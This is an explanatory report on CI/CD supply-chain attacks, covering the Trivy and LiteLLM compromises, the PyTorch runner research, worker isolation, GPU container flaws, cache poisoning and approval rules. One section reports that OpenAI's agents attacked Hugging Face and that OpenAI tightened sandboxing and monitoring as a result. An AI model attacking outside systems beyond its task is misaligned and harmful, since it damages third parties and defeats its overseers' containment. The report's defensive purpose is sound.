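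On March 19, at about 17:43 UTC, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the surviving access to compromise several Trivy products. It published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. It also changed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in a GitHub workflow, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. Other projects use a version tag, such as 0.34.2, to refer to a release. The malicious code in the two components collected credentials before the components did their normal work, so a pipeline could still produce a normal scan report. The altered trivy-action tags stayed in place for about 12 hours. Three days later the group used a separate stolen login to upload two more malicious Trivy versions to Docker Hub, a public store of container images.

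LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline on CircleCI, a commercial CI/CD service, and installed it without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), writing for LiteLLM in *Security Townhall Updates*, believe that a compromised Trivy read the environment variables during the scan and gave the attackers the credentials for publishing releases. They also blame running all of the pipeline's steps in one shared environment and using permanent release credentials.

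Boost Security could not confirm that route. The scanning job installed Trivy from Aqua Security's Linux package repository, and every log the researchers sampled from March 19 to 24 showed the clean version, 0.69.3. They considered it more likely that a developer or another job had downloaded the malicious version directly or as a container image. However, according to GitHub's advisory, Linux packages were among the compromised products for about three hours on March 19, so a run outside the sample may have installed a malicious package.

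With the stolen credentials, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24. They bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline, and the repository had no matching release. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, and its malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, whether or not anyone used LiteLLM.

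The releases were probably available for longer than the 40 minutes LiteLLM reported. PyPI, which removed them, reports two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure also fits Boost Security's timeline, in which the first public warning on GitHub came 69 minutes after the upload. By then, the attackers controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive. They used it to close the warning, and then made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Some of these contained the production set-ups of business customers.

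In August, researchers obtained the files the campaign had collected. GitGuardian (2026) reports that another security company, Hudson Rock, linked 118,829 captures from pipeline workers to 2,488 organisations. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that the totals in this research are not a count of victims, since a captured file does not show that anyone used the credentials in it.

Most of the exposure in these captures came from the poisoned Trivy scanner, which many organisations ran in jobs that had valuable secrets. In the 2,188 records SOCRadar examined, 95% of the organisations first appeared before March 24, and the earliest capture came 22 minutes after the attack on Trivy's tags began. These dates contradict GitGuardian's account, which attributes the captures to LiteLLM's 40 minutes on PyPI. OpenAI keys appeared in the records of 157 organisations.

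### Version tags and exact commits

TeamPCP could poison old versions of trivy-action because a tag is a movable pointer to a commit. Anyone with sufficient write access can make "0.34.2" point to different code, and every workflow that refers to 0.34.2 will fetch that code on its next run. The workflow file does not change, so its owners have nothing to review.

Pinning means referring to an exact commit by its full identifier, a string of letters and digits that Git calculates from the commit's contents and history. Changing the code changes the identifier, so an attacker cannot make an existing identifier refer to new code. In May 2026, attackers moved every tag of actions-cool/issues-helper, another GitHub component, to malicious code that read runners' memory. The security company StepSecurity, quoted by The Hacker News, said that only workflows pinned to a known good commit were safe.

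Pinning a component in a workflow does not by itself pin the other components it calls. Until April 2025, trivy-action referred to setup-trivy by a tag. According to GitHub's advisory, a workflow pinned to a trivy-action commit from before that date fetched safe code, which then fetched the malicious setup-trivy.

An exact identifier can also point to the wrong code. GitHub makes commits from a fork reachable through the original repository's address, so a reference can name a trusted project but lead to a commit the project never accepted, which researchers call an imposter commit. TeamPCP built the malicious Trivy release by replacing the reference to GitHub's own checkout component with a reference to an imposter commit. A reviewer who sees a new identifier has to confirm that the commit belongs to the project's history.

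GitHub's immutable releases are a partial alternative, because nobody can move the tag of a release published this way. Aqua Security had turned the feature on two weeks before the attack, and the one trivy-action tag that survived, 0.35.0, was the only one published since.

A lock file pins packages by listing the exact version and a checksum of everything a project installs. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file, so an altered file no longer matches it. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image because its build specified exact versions. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest release. It also recommends waiting, for example, three days before installing any new release, to give researchers time to find malware. This would also delay urgent security fixes, so some update tools exempt them.

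### Where narrower access would have broken the chain

The simplest protection for LiteLLM would have been to keep secrets out of its scanning job. The poisoned scanner would then have had access to source code that was already public, but not to a publishing password. Unlike pinning, this would work however the scanner was compromised, even if the team had pinned a malicious version by mistake. LiteLLM has since adopted this protection, and Dholakia and Jaff describe a new pipeline with isolated environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing.

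But it would not have helped if the attackers took the password from a developer's laptop, which Boost Security could not rule out. Trusted publishing protects better against that kind of theft, because no developer needs a copy of an upload token. To use it, LiteLLM would have had to move its releases off CircleCI, which PyPI did not list as a supported service. LiteLLM began moving them to GitHub's pipelines within days. Telnyx, a communications company whose Python package the same attackers poisoned, also switched to trusted publishing, according to Akamai (2026).

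Even trusted publishing might only have slowed these attackers down. They controlled the chief executive's GitHub account, and someone with that access may be able to change the release workflow and run it. But they would have had to make those changes in the repository, where colleagues might have noticed.

Identity tokens need the same care as stored secrets. CircleCI automatically included two of them in the variables of LiteLLM's scanning job. If a cloud role had trusted every job in the project, the poisoned scanner could have exchanged one for a cloud credential, so a trust rule has to distinguish the release job from the scanning job.

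### Malicious code in an authorised job

An identity token shows which job is running, but not whether its code is safe. If a malicious package runs inside the laboratory's deployment job, GitHub still signs the token and the cloud provider still returns a credential. The malware can use the credential there or send it to another machine to use until it expires. Even if the credential expires after an hour, that is enough time for an automated attack. Limiting the worker's outgoing connections can make the credential harder to steal.

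The laboratory can reduce this risk by running as little outside code as possible in the job that holds the credential. One job, with no permission to request an identity token, downloads the packages and builds the software. A second job receives the finished files and only uploads or installs them. Malware in the build can still tamper with those files, but it cannot take the credential and use it for something else. This arrangement takes more time to set up, and the two jobs need a safe way to pass the files.

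The same approach can remove signing keys from pipelines. After the October 2026 attack, LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its container images. In November, it announced that it now signs its releases without a stored key. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but malicious code that controls the release job can still obtain a valid signature.

### Revoking a leaked secret

Deleting an exposed key from a file does not stop it from working. The service that issued the key keeps its own record of which keys are valid and will accept a copy from anyone. Copies may remain in the repository's history, in colleagues' downloads and with anyone who copied the key before it was deleted. LiteLLM deleted an exposed administrative key within about three hours in May 2026, but GitGuardian reports that nobody revoked it and an attacker used it in October.

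Copies of a leaked secret keep working until the issuing service revokes it. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) describes how GitLab automatically revokes its own tokens when it finds them in code and notifies other providers about theirs. Someone has to revoke other secrets by hand and then check that they no longer work.

Rotation means issuing a new secret and revoking the old one. During routine maintenance, a team usually installs the new secret before revoking the old one so that nothing stops working, but Aqua Security's experience shows that this overlap is dangerous when an attacker still has access. After a theft, the laboratory should instead pause its pipelines and first revoke any credential that can read or change other secrets. It can then revoke the rest and issue replacements from a machine it knows to be clean. Deployments will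 stop in the meantime. LiteLLM published no releases for six days after the March attack while it replaced its credentials and rebuilt its pipeline.

Recovering from a compromise is quicker when the job holds fewer secrets. A team that finds malware in a job with 230 secrets has to work out what each one opens and then replace them all. If the job had only a short-lived cloud credential, the team can wait for it to expire or, if the provider allows, block it at once. Credentials already issued stay valid even if the team changes the trust rule, because the rule only controls the issuing of new ones.

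After any theft that reaches a cloud account, the laboratory should check its trust rules. An attacker can alter them to let in an outside identity, as in wfx-loot, and keep that access after every secret has been changed. The laboratory can compare the rules in the cloud with those in its infrastructure-as-code files, provided it also checks the files for tampering. It should also deny its ordinary deployment role the right to edit trust rules, because malware that controls a single deployment can otherwise create its own way back into the cluster.

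## Isolating the workers that run the jobs

Keeping the deployment secret out of the test job protects the example laboratory only if the test job cannot interfere with the deployment job. The laboratory's GPU workers are persistent, so a hostile test can leave a program running on one of them. If a deployment job later starts on the same machine, that program can copy the job's credential for the training cluster.

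### What one job can leave for the next

Leftovers on a persistent worker can affect later jobs in several ways.

| Left on the worker | What can happen in a later job |
|---|---|
| Altered files | The job runs a changed compiler or script under its usual name |
| A background process | The process reads the job's files and secrets while the job runs |
| Downloaded packages, container images and source code | The job builds from a tampered copy, or opens private material its author has no right to see |
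| Credentials | A hostile job copies a key that an honest job saved to disk |

Some of these problems can arise without malware. GitLab's *Security for self-managed runners* describes a worker that downloads a private container image for one user after checking that user's credentials. If the worker's settings let it reuse stored images, another user's job can run the same image without credentials. A worker can also keep a copy of a project's source code to save time, and anyone who can write to that copy can add code that runs in other people's pipelines. GitLab offers an option to empty the build directory after each job, which removes leftover source code but not background processes or altered system files.

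Destroying the machine after one job removes everything in the table. As the cloud company Tenki explains, GitHub's "ephemeral" setting only makes the worker's program unregister from GitHub and exit after a single job. Some other system has to destroy the machine. If a script registers the same machine again instead, whatever the last job left will still be there for the next job.

A new worker can also be compromised from the start if the image it runs from, a saved copy of a prepared disk, contains malicious code. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, Khan (2023) describes a misconfiguration that gave him access to internal GitHub infrastructure and secrets. He thought it very likely that an attacker could have used this access to put malicious code into the images for all of GitHub's hosted workers. Every job on those workers would then have run on a new but compromised machine.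 GitHub paid him $20,000 for the report. A laboratory that builds its own worker images should protect the pipeline that builds them as carefully as the one that deploys to its cluster.

### How two researchers reached PyTorch's releases

Khan then worked with John Stawinski, another security researcher, to look for the same weakness elsewhere, and in August 2023 they demonstrated it on PyTorch. Stawinski's account shows how far an attacker can get from one reused machine.

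PyTorch's public repository had more than 70 workflows, some of which ran on the project's own persistent workers. By default, GitHub let any workflow in a repository, including one from a stranger's fork, use the workers attached to that repository. After PyTorch accepted a typo fix from the researchers, their later jobs ran without approval. They opened a draft pull request, which did not notify the maintainers, and its jobs ran on three of PyTorch's workers.

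Each job left a remote-control program behind. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* explains that the researchers used a second copy of GitHub's own worker software, so it raised no suspicion. They had full administrator rights on at least one machine.

GitHub issues each job a temporary token for the repository, and PyTorch's jobs kept it on the worker's disk while they ran. The researchers waited until a job with permission to change the repository started on the compromised worker, then copied its token. They used it to delete the logs of their own jobs and, as proof of access, to add Stawinski's name to the title of PyTorch's latest release. An attacker could have used the same token to attach a malicious download to that release.

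The most valuable secrets were in jobs that ran on GitHub's hosted workers, where the remote-control program could not reach them. But the stolen token let the researchers start workflows on a branch of their own. They altered a script that one workflow called, and the workflow ran it with two permanent GitHub tokens. These gave access to more than 93 repositories, with administrator rights over several. The researchers used a similar method to obtain Amazon keys that could write to a store of PyTorch releases, although they did not establish who downloaded releases from it.

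Clean workers did not protect the release credentials, because the jobs on them followed instructions from an unreviewed branch. Storing the credentials in an environment restricted to the deployment branch would have kept them from those jobs. Running every job on a single-use worker would have prevented the theft of the first token, because no later job would have run on a machine the researchers controlled.

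The two men were doing research and did not publish a malicious release. They reported the problem on August 9, 2023, to Meta, where PyTorch originated. Meta considered it mitigated by October 16, but the researchers disagreed. In December, Meta paid them $5,000 plus 10% for the delay. PyTorch had already been warned earlier in 2023, when Marcus Young ran his own code on a single PyTorch worker and received $10,000 for reporting it. Stawinski argues that the project should have locked down its workers then.

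### How PyTorch runs its jobs now

PyTorch once used single-use Linux workers more widely. Uriegas made them persistent in *ci*, a change to the project's configuration, because creating a machine for every job used up the project's quota of requests to Amazon and GitHub, which could leave jobs queued.

GitHub recommends attaching an organisation's own workers only to private repositories, according to DevClass. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* gives the same advice, and says projects that don't follow it should approve every outside contributor's run and destroy each worker afterwards. PyTorch cannot easily restrict its workers to private repositories, because much of its code needs testing on GPUs and other specialised hardware.

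PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as distributed with version 2.6.0, accepts that some workers still run unrelated pull requests one after another. The maintainers plan for the compromise of those machines, and keep anything valuable away from them:

- PyTorch does not rely on GitHub's repository secrets, since a hostile job on a reused worker could steal them.
- Release builds and uploads run only on single-use machines. Upload jobs also run in environments restricted to protected branches.
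- The credentials for publishing to PyPI are never in GitHub's storage, so a person has to complete each release by hand.
- The automated account that merges code runs only on single-use workers.

Outsiders' jobs need approval, but PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access to keep the number of approvals manageable. Someone who steals one of their accounts can therefore still run code on a reused worker. Under the policy, doing so should no longer get them a publishing credential.

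According to PyTorch's *Migrating a workflow from EC2 to OSDC*, the project has since begun gradually moving jobs from virtual machines rented from Amazon to workers that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Jobs on the old workers run directly on the virtual machine, while jobs on the new ones run inside a container, so the strength of the container's boundary matters more.

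### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and programs use system calls to request access to them. The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a hostile job can reach.

| How the job runs | What hostile code must break to control the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the worker | At most, the limits on the user account that runs jobs | None |
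| Privileged container | Very little, since the job can have administrator rights on the host | Almost none |
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel or the software that runs the container | Little |
| gVisor | gVisor's substitute kernel, then the limits around it | Slower system calls, and some programs do not work |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, which separates virtual machines, or the devices it simulates | Memory for a second operating system, and a slower start |

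An ordinary container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but the host's kernel enforces that separation and also handles the container's system calls. A flaw in how the kernel handles any call the job can make may let the job escape to the host.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second, smaller kernel between the job and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the job's system calls itself. An attacker who takes it over still has to escape from a process that can make only a limited set of requests to the host.

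A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code that takes control of that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, the code also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in an emulated device such as a network card.

According to GitLab, jobs should run directly on a worker only if the builds are trusted. It considers unprivileged Docker containers safe, with further restrictions on the job's user account, and rates a form of full virtualisation the safest of the options it compares. Teams sometimes turn on privileged mode so that a job can build container images. GitLab warns that this effectively disables the container's security mechanisms, and recommends running such jobs only on isolated, single-use virtual machines.

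The slowdown from gVisor depends on what a job does. Long calculations that make few system calls run at nearly full speed, whereas opening thousands of small files can be much slower. Suppose a test spends 10% of its time on system calls and gVisor makes them take five times as long. The whole test then takes 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as long. If system calls took up only 1% of the time, the test would take 1.04 times as long. The laboratory should time its own tests before it chooses a sandbox.

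These sandboxes all protect the host and its other jobs, but none of them hides a job's own secrets from malicious code inside that job.

### Why GPU jobs are harder to isolate

Organisations reuse GPU machines because they have few of them. PyTorch's migration guide, for example, mentions tests on the project's Kubernetes system for "the single B200 we own" (an NVIDIA data-centre GPU). A project with only one machine of a given type cannot reserve a separate one for untrusted code.

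The GPU driver, the software that controls the device, normally runs inside the host's kernel with full privileges, and a container that uses the GPU sends requests to it directly. A flaw in the driver can therefore let a job escape the container. gVisor can restrict the requests a job makes, but it passes the permitted ones to the same driver.

Giving a virtual machine a whole GPU is safer because the driver then runs inside the virtual machine, but no other virtual machine can use that GPU at the same time. NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager lets several virtual machines share one GPU, but it runs on the host and can have flaws of its own. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists both the manager and NVIDIA's Linux driver among the products affected by a memory-handling flaw.

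The software that makes GPUs available inside containers has also had serious flaws. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which prepares a container to use the host's GPUs, needs high privileges on the host, so a mistake in the toolkit can let a container's author act there. The severity scores below are out of 10 on the industry's common scale.

| Flaw | Severity | Affected versions of the toolkit | Weakness |
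|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | 1.16.1, in its default configuration | An attacker can change something between the toolkit's check and its use |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | All up to 1.17.7 | An attacker can run code with elevated permissions while the toolkit prepares the container |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | All up to 1.19.0 | An attacker can change something between the toolkit's check and its use |

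Researchers at Wiz discovered the 2024 flaw, which allowed a container to take control of its host, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover*. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* quotes NVIDIA's advisory on the 2025 flaw, which BeyondMachines also describes as a container escape. NVIDIA published the record of the third flaw on July 1, 2026. The record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), rates the attack as difficult but requiring only low privileges, which someone who writes a test job would usually have.

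Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so customers must install version 1.19.1. The example laboratory needs to be able to take its GPU workers out of service at short notice for such updates. It should also assume that a hostile GPU job in a container may sometimes gain control of the machine, and should not run a trusted job on the same machine alongside or after it.

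Isolation is easier if the GPUs are reserved for jobs that need them. The deployment job only packages code and installs it on the cluster, so it can run on a cheap, single-use virtual machine with no GPU. So can linters and most unit tests. The laboratory can keep persistent GPU workers for the remaining tests and regularly reinstall them from a clean image. A hostile test could still interfere with other tests or steal the sample of training data, but there would be no deployment credential on the machine to steal.

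### Separate pools for tests and deployment

A pool is a group of workers that accept the same kinds of job. The laboratory could divide its workers into three.

| Pool | Workers | Credentials | Permitted outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without a GPU | Single-use virtual machines | None | GitHub and an internal store of packages |
| GPU tests | Persistent machines, reinstalled regularly | Read access to the sample of training data | The same, and the store with the sample |
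| Deployment | Single-use virtual machines without a GPU | Short-lived credential for the cluster | GitHub, the cloud's identity service and the cluster |

Each pool needs its own restrictions on which jobs it accepts. If the workflow file alone determines the pool, an attacker can create a branch with a workflow that runs in the deployment pool. GitLab can restrict a worker to jobs on protected branches, and GitHub lets an organisation limit a group of workers to chosen repositories and workflows. Sharing workers more widely requires fewer machines, but Tenki points out that it also increases the damage from a compromised one.

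A draft proposal from Apache Airflow, an open-source tool for scheduling data processing, would allow only trusted runs on donated Amazon machines. The project wanted to use the machines for some of its tests because it shared a crowded pool of GitHub-hosted workers with other Apache projects.

Nobody should be able to log in to a deployment worker during normal operation. A person with administrator rights on the worker could read the cluster credential from a running job or change already reviewed software as it is being installed. Engineers can diagnose most failures from logs that the worker sends elsewhere. If someone must log in during an emergency, the laboratory can require a second person's consent, record the session and destroy the worker afterwards.

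The worker's identity also needs protection. GitLab's workers use a token to identify themselves to the server, and GitLab warns that a cloned worker could pick up jobs meant for the original. Someone who copied a deployment worker's token might receive later deployment jobs, and the secrets those jobs use, on another machine. GitLab also recommends blocking logins from the internet and restricting traffic between workers, so that an attacker who controls one worker can't move directly to another.

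### Outgoing connections and cloud metadata

Even when incoming logins are blocked, a hostile job can open a connection to its author's server and receive commands through it. To prevent this, the laboratory can deny all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. In the GhostAction attacks, the planted workflows sent secrets to the attackers' server, which would not have been on such a list.

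GitLab notes that every worker has to reach the GitLab server and that most jobs also need the internet to download packages. An internal store of approved packages makes it practical to limit workers to a short list of network destinations, because workers download from the store and only the store connects to public indexes. Someone has to add new packages to the store and remove compromised ones.

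Attackers can still send stolen data through an allowed destination. The PyTorch researchers controlled their remote program through GitHub, which GitHub workers must be able to reach. Gheist collected secrets from GitHub's job logs. A rule that allows connections to GitHub usually also allows access to an attacker's account there, so a list of allowed destinations mainly stops malware that uses its own server. Such a list is more effective on deployment workers, which need few destinations and should run little outside code.

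The laboratory should enforce the list outside the worker, in the cloud network or on a separate gateway. If the firewall runs on the worker itself, hostile code that gains administrator rights can switch it off.

Cloud workers also need protection from misuse of the provider's metadata service, which runs at an address that only the machine itself can reach. The service supplies details such as the machine's name and, if an administrator has given the machine a role, temporary credentials for that role. Any program on the worker may be able to request these credentials, so a test job with no secrets in its workflow file could obtain every permission the worker has.

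GitLab recommends filtering access to metadata services. The laboratory can block jobs from reaching the service's address and give the worker's role as few permissions as possible. A job that needs cloud access can exchange its own identity token for a cloud credential instead. Amazon's newer metadata service requires a program to request a session token before it can read metadata. This helps against an outsider who tricks a web server into forwarding a single request, but hostile code already running on the worker can make both requests.

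### Ultralytics and the poisoned cache

A cache remains after a single-use worker is destroyed, so it can carry malicious files to the next one. This happened to Ultralytics in December 2024, when attackers targeted the GitHub cache that the project used while building its releases, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The real release workflow then built and published packages containing the attackers' code. Investigators could tell from the signed publishing records that the packages had been published by this workflow and not with a stolen upload token. That narrowed the search to the source code and the build, and they eventually traced the attack to the cache.

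The first malicious Ultralytics version, 8.3.41, appeared on December 4 and stayed available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). About three and a half hours after it was removed, the project's workflow published another, 8.3.42, which was available for an hour. Removing a bad package doesn't fix the pipeline that built it, so a team that suspects its cache is compromised should stop releases, delete the cache and rebuild from clean sources.

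On December 7 the attackers used an old upload token to publish two more versions, which had no matching activity in the repository and no signed publishing record. Cleaning the cache would not have stopped these releases, because the token had probably been available to the compromised workflow and nobody had revoked it.

PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches when they build and publish releases. PyTorch follows the same rule and builds every release from scratch, which its policy describes as much slower than its test builds. The test builds share a cache, so the policy forbids publishing their output for general use or running it anywhere that has access to sensitive information.

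GitHub's 2026 restriction on cache writing applies only to jobs that strangers can trigger. The laboratory's own trusted jobs can still write to caches, so a malicious package in a test on the default branch could write to one that the deployment job later reads. The simplest solution is to let test jobs share a cache and give the deployment job none.

Stored container images present a similar risk. PyTorch prepares images with its tools preinstalled and configures its image store so that nobody can overwrite an existing tag. This prevents a hostile pull request from altering an image that other jobs already use.

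### OpenAI's rules for code that models write

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced isolation rules for its frontier research, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence showed dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model. The rules cover the environments where OpenAI trains and evaluates models, which is a much wider scope than CI/CD workers. The problem is similar because these environments also run code that nobody has reviewed.

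OpenAI describes the sandboxes it uses for some training and evaluation as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. It requires stronger isolation for untrusted code, and also for software that could be compromised by processing a model's output. For example, a program that grades a model's answers may never run them as code, but a crafted answer could exploit a flaw in how the program reads files and take control of it.

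OpenAI assumes that some sandboxes will fail, so it designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and began investing in automated tests that use its models to attack the boundaries continuously. Its strictest requirements apply to Astra, its cyber models and all other cyber-related workloads.

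OpenAI introduced the rules in stages. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload before letting it resume. The company told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that it had underscored their urgency.

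By November, OpenAI was also relying more on monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Under its August procedure, staff are expected to pause an activity if a likely breach of a critical boundary triggers an alert and they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

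Model-written code also reaches ordinary pipelines. When a coding agent opens a pull request from a branch inside the repository, GitHub runs the tests with the same access as an employee's code, unless the organisation has set narrower limits. The example laboratory can run the tests for these pull requests on the pool without credentials, whichever account opened them. If a change needs a GPU test, an engineer can read the change before starting the test by hand.

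## Requiring more than one person to approve a change

Even an isolated deployment worker installs whatever the deployment branch contains. In the example laboratory, any of the 20 engineers can merge into that branch alone, so an attacker who steals one account can put hostile code on the training cluster through the normal pipeline. Multi-party approval prevents this, as long as nobody can bypass the rule or satisfy it alone.

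### Approving a merge and approving a deployment

A colleague who approves a merge judges whether the code is correct and harmless, while someone who approves a deployment judges whether a particular version should go onto a particular system now. The laboratory's pipeline deploys after every merge, so a single approval would have to cover both judgments.

A separate approval for deployment also protects against attacks that don't involve merging a change. For example, an attacker who can start the deployment pipeline by hand might install an old version that passed review before anyone found a serious flaw in it.

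On GitHub, a team can attach the deployment approval to an environment, such as "production". An administrator names up to six people or teams as reviewers, and any job that uses the environment waits for approval. Only one of them needs to approve the job before the worker receives the environment's secrets. A reviewer who started the job can approve it themselves unless the administrator has turned on a setting that forbids this. Administrators can also skip the wait unless the environment's settings prevent it.

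With infrastructure as code, one approver should review the edited text before it is merged, and the other should review the plan that the pipeline can produce before applying the edit. The plan lists every machine, network route and permission that the edit would create, change or delete. A one-line edit to a shared definition might widen the permissions of 40 cloud roles, which is easy to miss in the text but obvious in the plan. The pipeline should save the approved plan and apply exactly that one, because a plan calculated after the approval could differ.

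### Settings that decide whether the merge rule holds

GitHub does not count an author's approval of their own pull request, so a rule requiring one approval normally takes two accounts to satisfy. Several other settings determine whether one account can bypass the rule.

| Setting | What can happen without it | Choice for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | An engineer merges a change that nobody else has approved | At least one, and two for the branch that deploys to the cluster |
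| Code owners | Any colleague can approve a change to the pipeline or to cloud permissions | Named approvers for those files |
| Cancelling approvals after new commits | An author adds hostile code after a colleague has approved | On |
| Barring the last author from approving | An engineer adds code to a colleague's pull request and then approves it | On |
| Required tests | An engineer merges code that failed its tests or never ran them | On, with the test definition out of the author's reach |
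| Administrator override | An owner merges without any approval | Off, with an alert whenever someone changes the rule |

Even if new commits cancel old approvals, the laboratory still has to require approval of the latest commits from someone other than the person who added them. Suppose one engineer has opened a harmless pull request, and a thief controls another engineer's account. The thief adds a hostile commit to the first engineer's branch, which cancels any existing approval, and then approves the pull request. This approval counts because it is newer than the commit and comes from an account that did not open the pull request, so the thief has used one stolen account to both write and approve the code.

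The order of lines in the code owners file matters because GitHub applies only the last line that matches a given path. If the laboratory assigns the workflow folder to its two administrators near the top and later adds a line that assigns everything to all 20 engineers, the later line overrides the earlier one. When a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. GitHub reads the owners file from the branch that will receive the change, so people cannot choose their own approver by editing that file in the same pull request.

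Required tests catch mistakes, but they are weak evidence that a change is safe, because an attacker can write hostile code that passes them. GitHub also counts a job as successful if it was skipped because of its own conditions, so someone who can edit the workflow may be able to pass a required test by making it skip. A required workflow in a separate repository avoids this problem. Any account with write access can also report a test result unless the rule specifies which application must report it, and the wfx-loot attacker forged such results.

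If the laboratory turns off administrator override, an owner's pull requests have to pass the same checks as everyone else's. But the owner can still suspend the rule in the settings, merge, and restore the rule a minute later. Turning off override therefore prevents hasty merges by honest owners and leaves a record when an owner suspends the rule, but it does not stop an attacker who controls an owner's account.

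The laboratory can make such a theft less likely if its two owners do their daily work from ordinary accounts, use the owner accounts only for administration, and never give an owner's token to a program. It should also send GitHub's record of rule changes to a separate system that raises an alarm no owner can silence. If an outage justifies an override, the laboratory can require a second person's consent by telephone, restore the rule the same day, and review the merged code afterwards.

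### How much a second account helps

Simple arithmetic shows how much protection an override removes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 20 accounts has a 2% chance of compromise in a year and that the compromises are independent. The chance that no account falls is 0.98²⁰, so:

- At least one account falls: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33.2%
- Exactly one falls: 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 27.2%
- At least two fall: 1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 6.0%

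If any engineer can merge alone, an attacker needs only one account, and the annual risk is 33.2%. Requiring two accounts for every merge lowers the risk to 6.0%.

Now suppose either of the two owners can override the rule alone. The laboratory is then safe only if no account falls, or if exactly one falls and it belongs to one of the 18 other engineers:

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 18 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 8.7%

Some events expose every account at once, such as a poisoned package that all the engineers install. If there is also an independent 5% chance of such an event in the year, the laboratory has to avoid both the event and the other failures:

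1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.087) ≈ 13.3%

The same method gives the risk if the laboratory requires two approvals besides the author, so that an attacker needs three accounts.

| Rule | Independent compromises only | With the 5% event as well |
|---|---|---|
| One account is enough | 33.2% | 36.6% |
| Two accounts, no override | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Two accounts, either owner can override | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| Three accounts, no override | 0.7% | 5.7% |
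| Three accounts, either owner can override | 4.5% | 9.2% |

Requiring a third account cuts the risk from 6.0% to 0.7% when there is no override or shared event, but only from 13.3% to 9.2% when there are both. A laboratory with both would do better to protect its owners' accounts and reduce what a single event can expose than to add more approvers. The percentages depend entirely on the invented 2% and 5%, but the pattern holds whenever compromises are rare and some happen together.

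### LiteLLM's release of October 21, 2026

The October attack on LiteLLM combined an owner's override with several linked thefts. The company had strengthened its release process after the poisoned releases in March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade press report, releases came from a private repository through trusted publishing, and only an account tied to one laptop in the company's office could publish them. On October 21 the pipeline still built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

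Wang traces the attack to the key that the company exposed in May and never revoked. It was the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and opened pull requests. The platform needed a GitHub token to open them, and LiteLLM had given it one from an organisation owner's account, with all of the owner's rights. LiteLLM could instead have created an account for the platform with access to a few repositories.

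On October 10 the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the owner's token. The token came from GitHub's command-line program, which issues it after the user logs in with a password and a second factor. GitHub asks people to confirm their identity again before some sensitive changes on its website, but Wang notes that these tokens are exempt. The attacker therefore had an owner's access to every repository without needing the owner's password, phone or security key.

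The attacker then planted workflows on branches of internal repositories, as in Gheist, and used them to obtain similar tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights and tokens for other internal systems. One exposed key led to the theft of three GitHub identities, with each theft making the next one easier.

With three identities, the attacker could propose a hostile change as one engineer and approve it as another, making it look like ordinary teamwork. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the attacker tried to alter the repository that controls releases so that the pipeline would take LiteLLM's source code from a malicious repository, whose near-identical name later appeared in the build records.

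LiteLLM's merge rule restricted approvals on the release repository so heavily that the attacker could not get a change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to bypass and disable the restrictions, and pushed the change directly.

The release still needed one approval before publication. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and the special account on the office device approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed this rule so that any engineer could approve a release started by another. It did this to allow more frequent releases and to deliver fixes for older versions. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

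The malicious version reached the public registries at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copies were frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. Martin cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads, and found no affected organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

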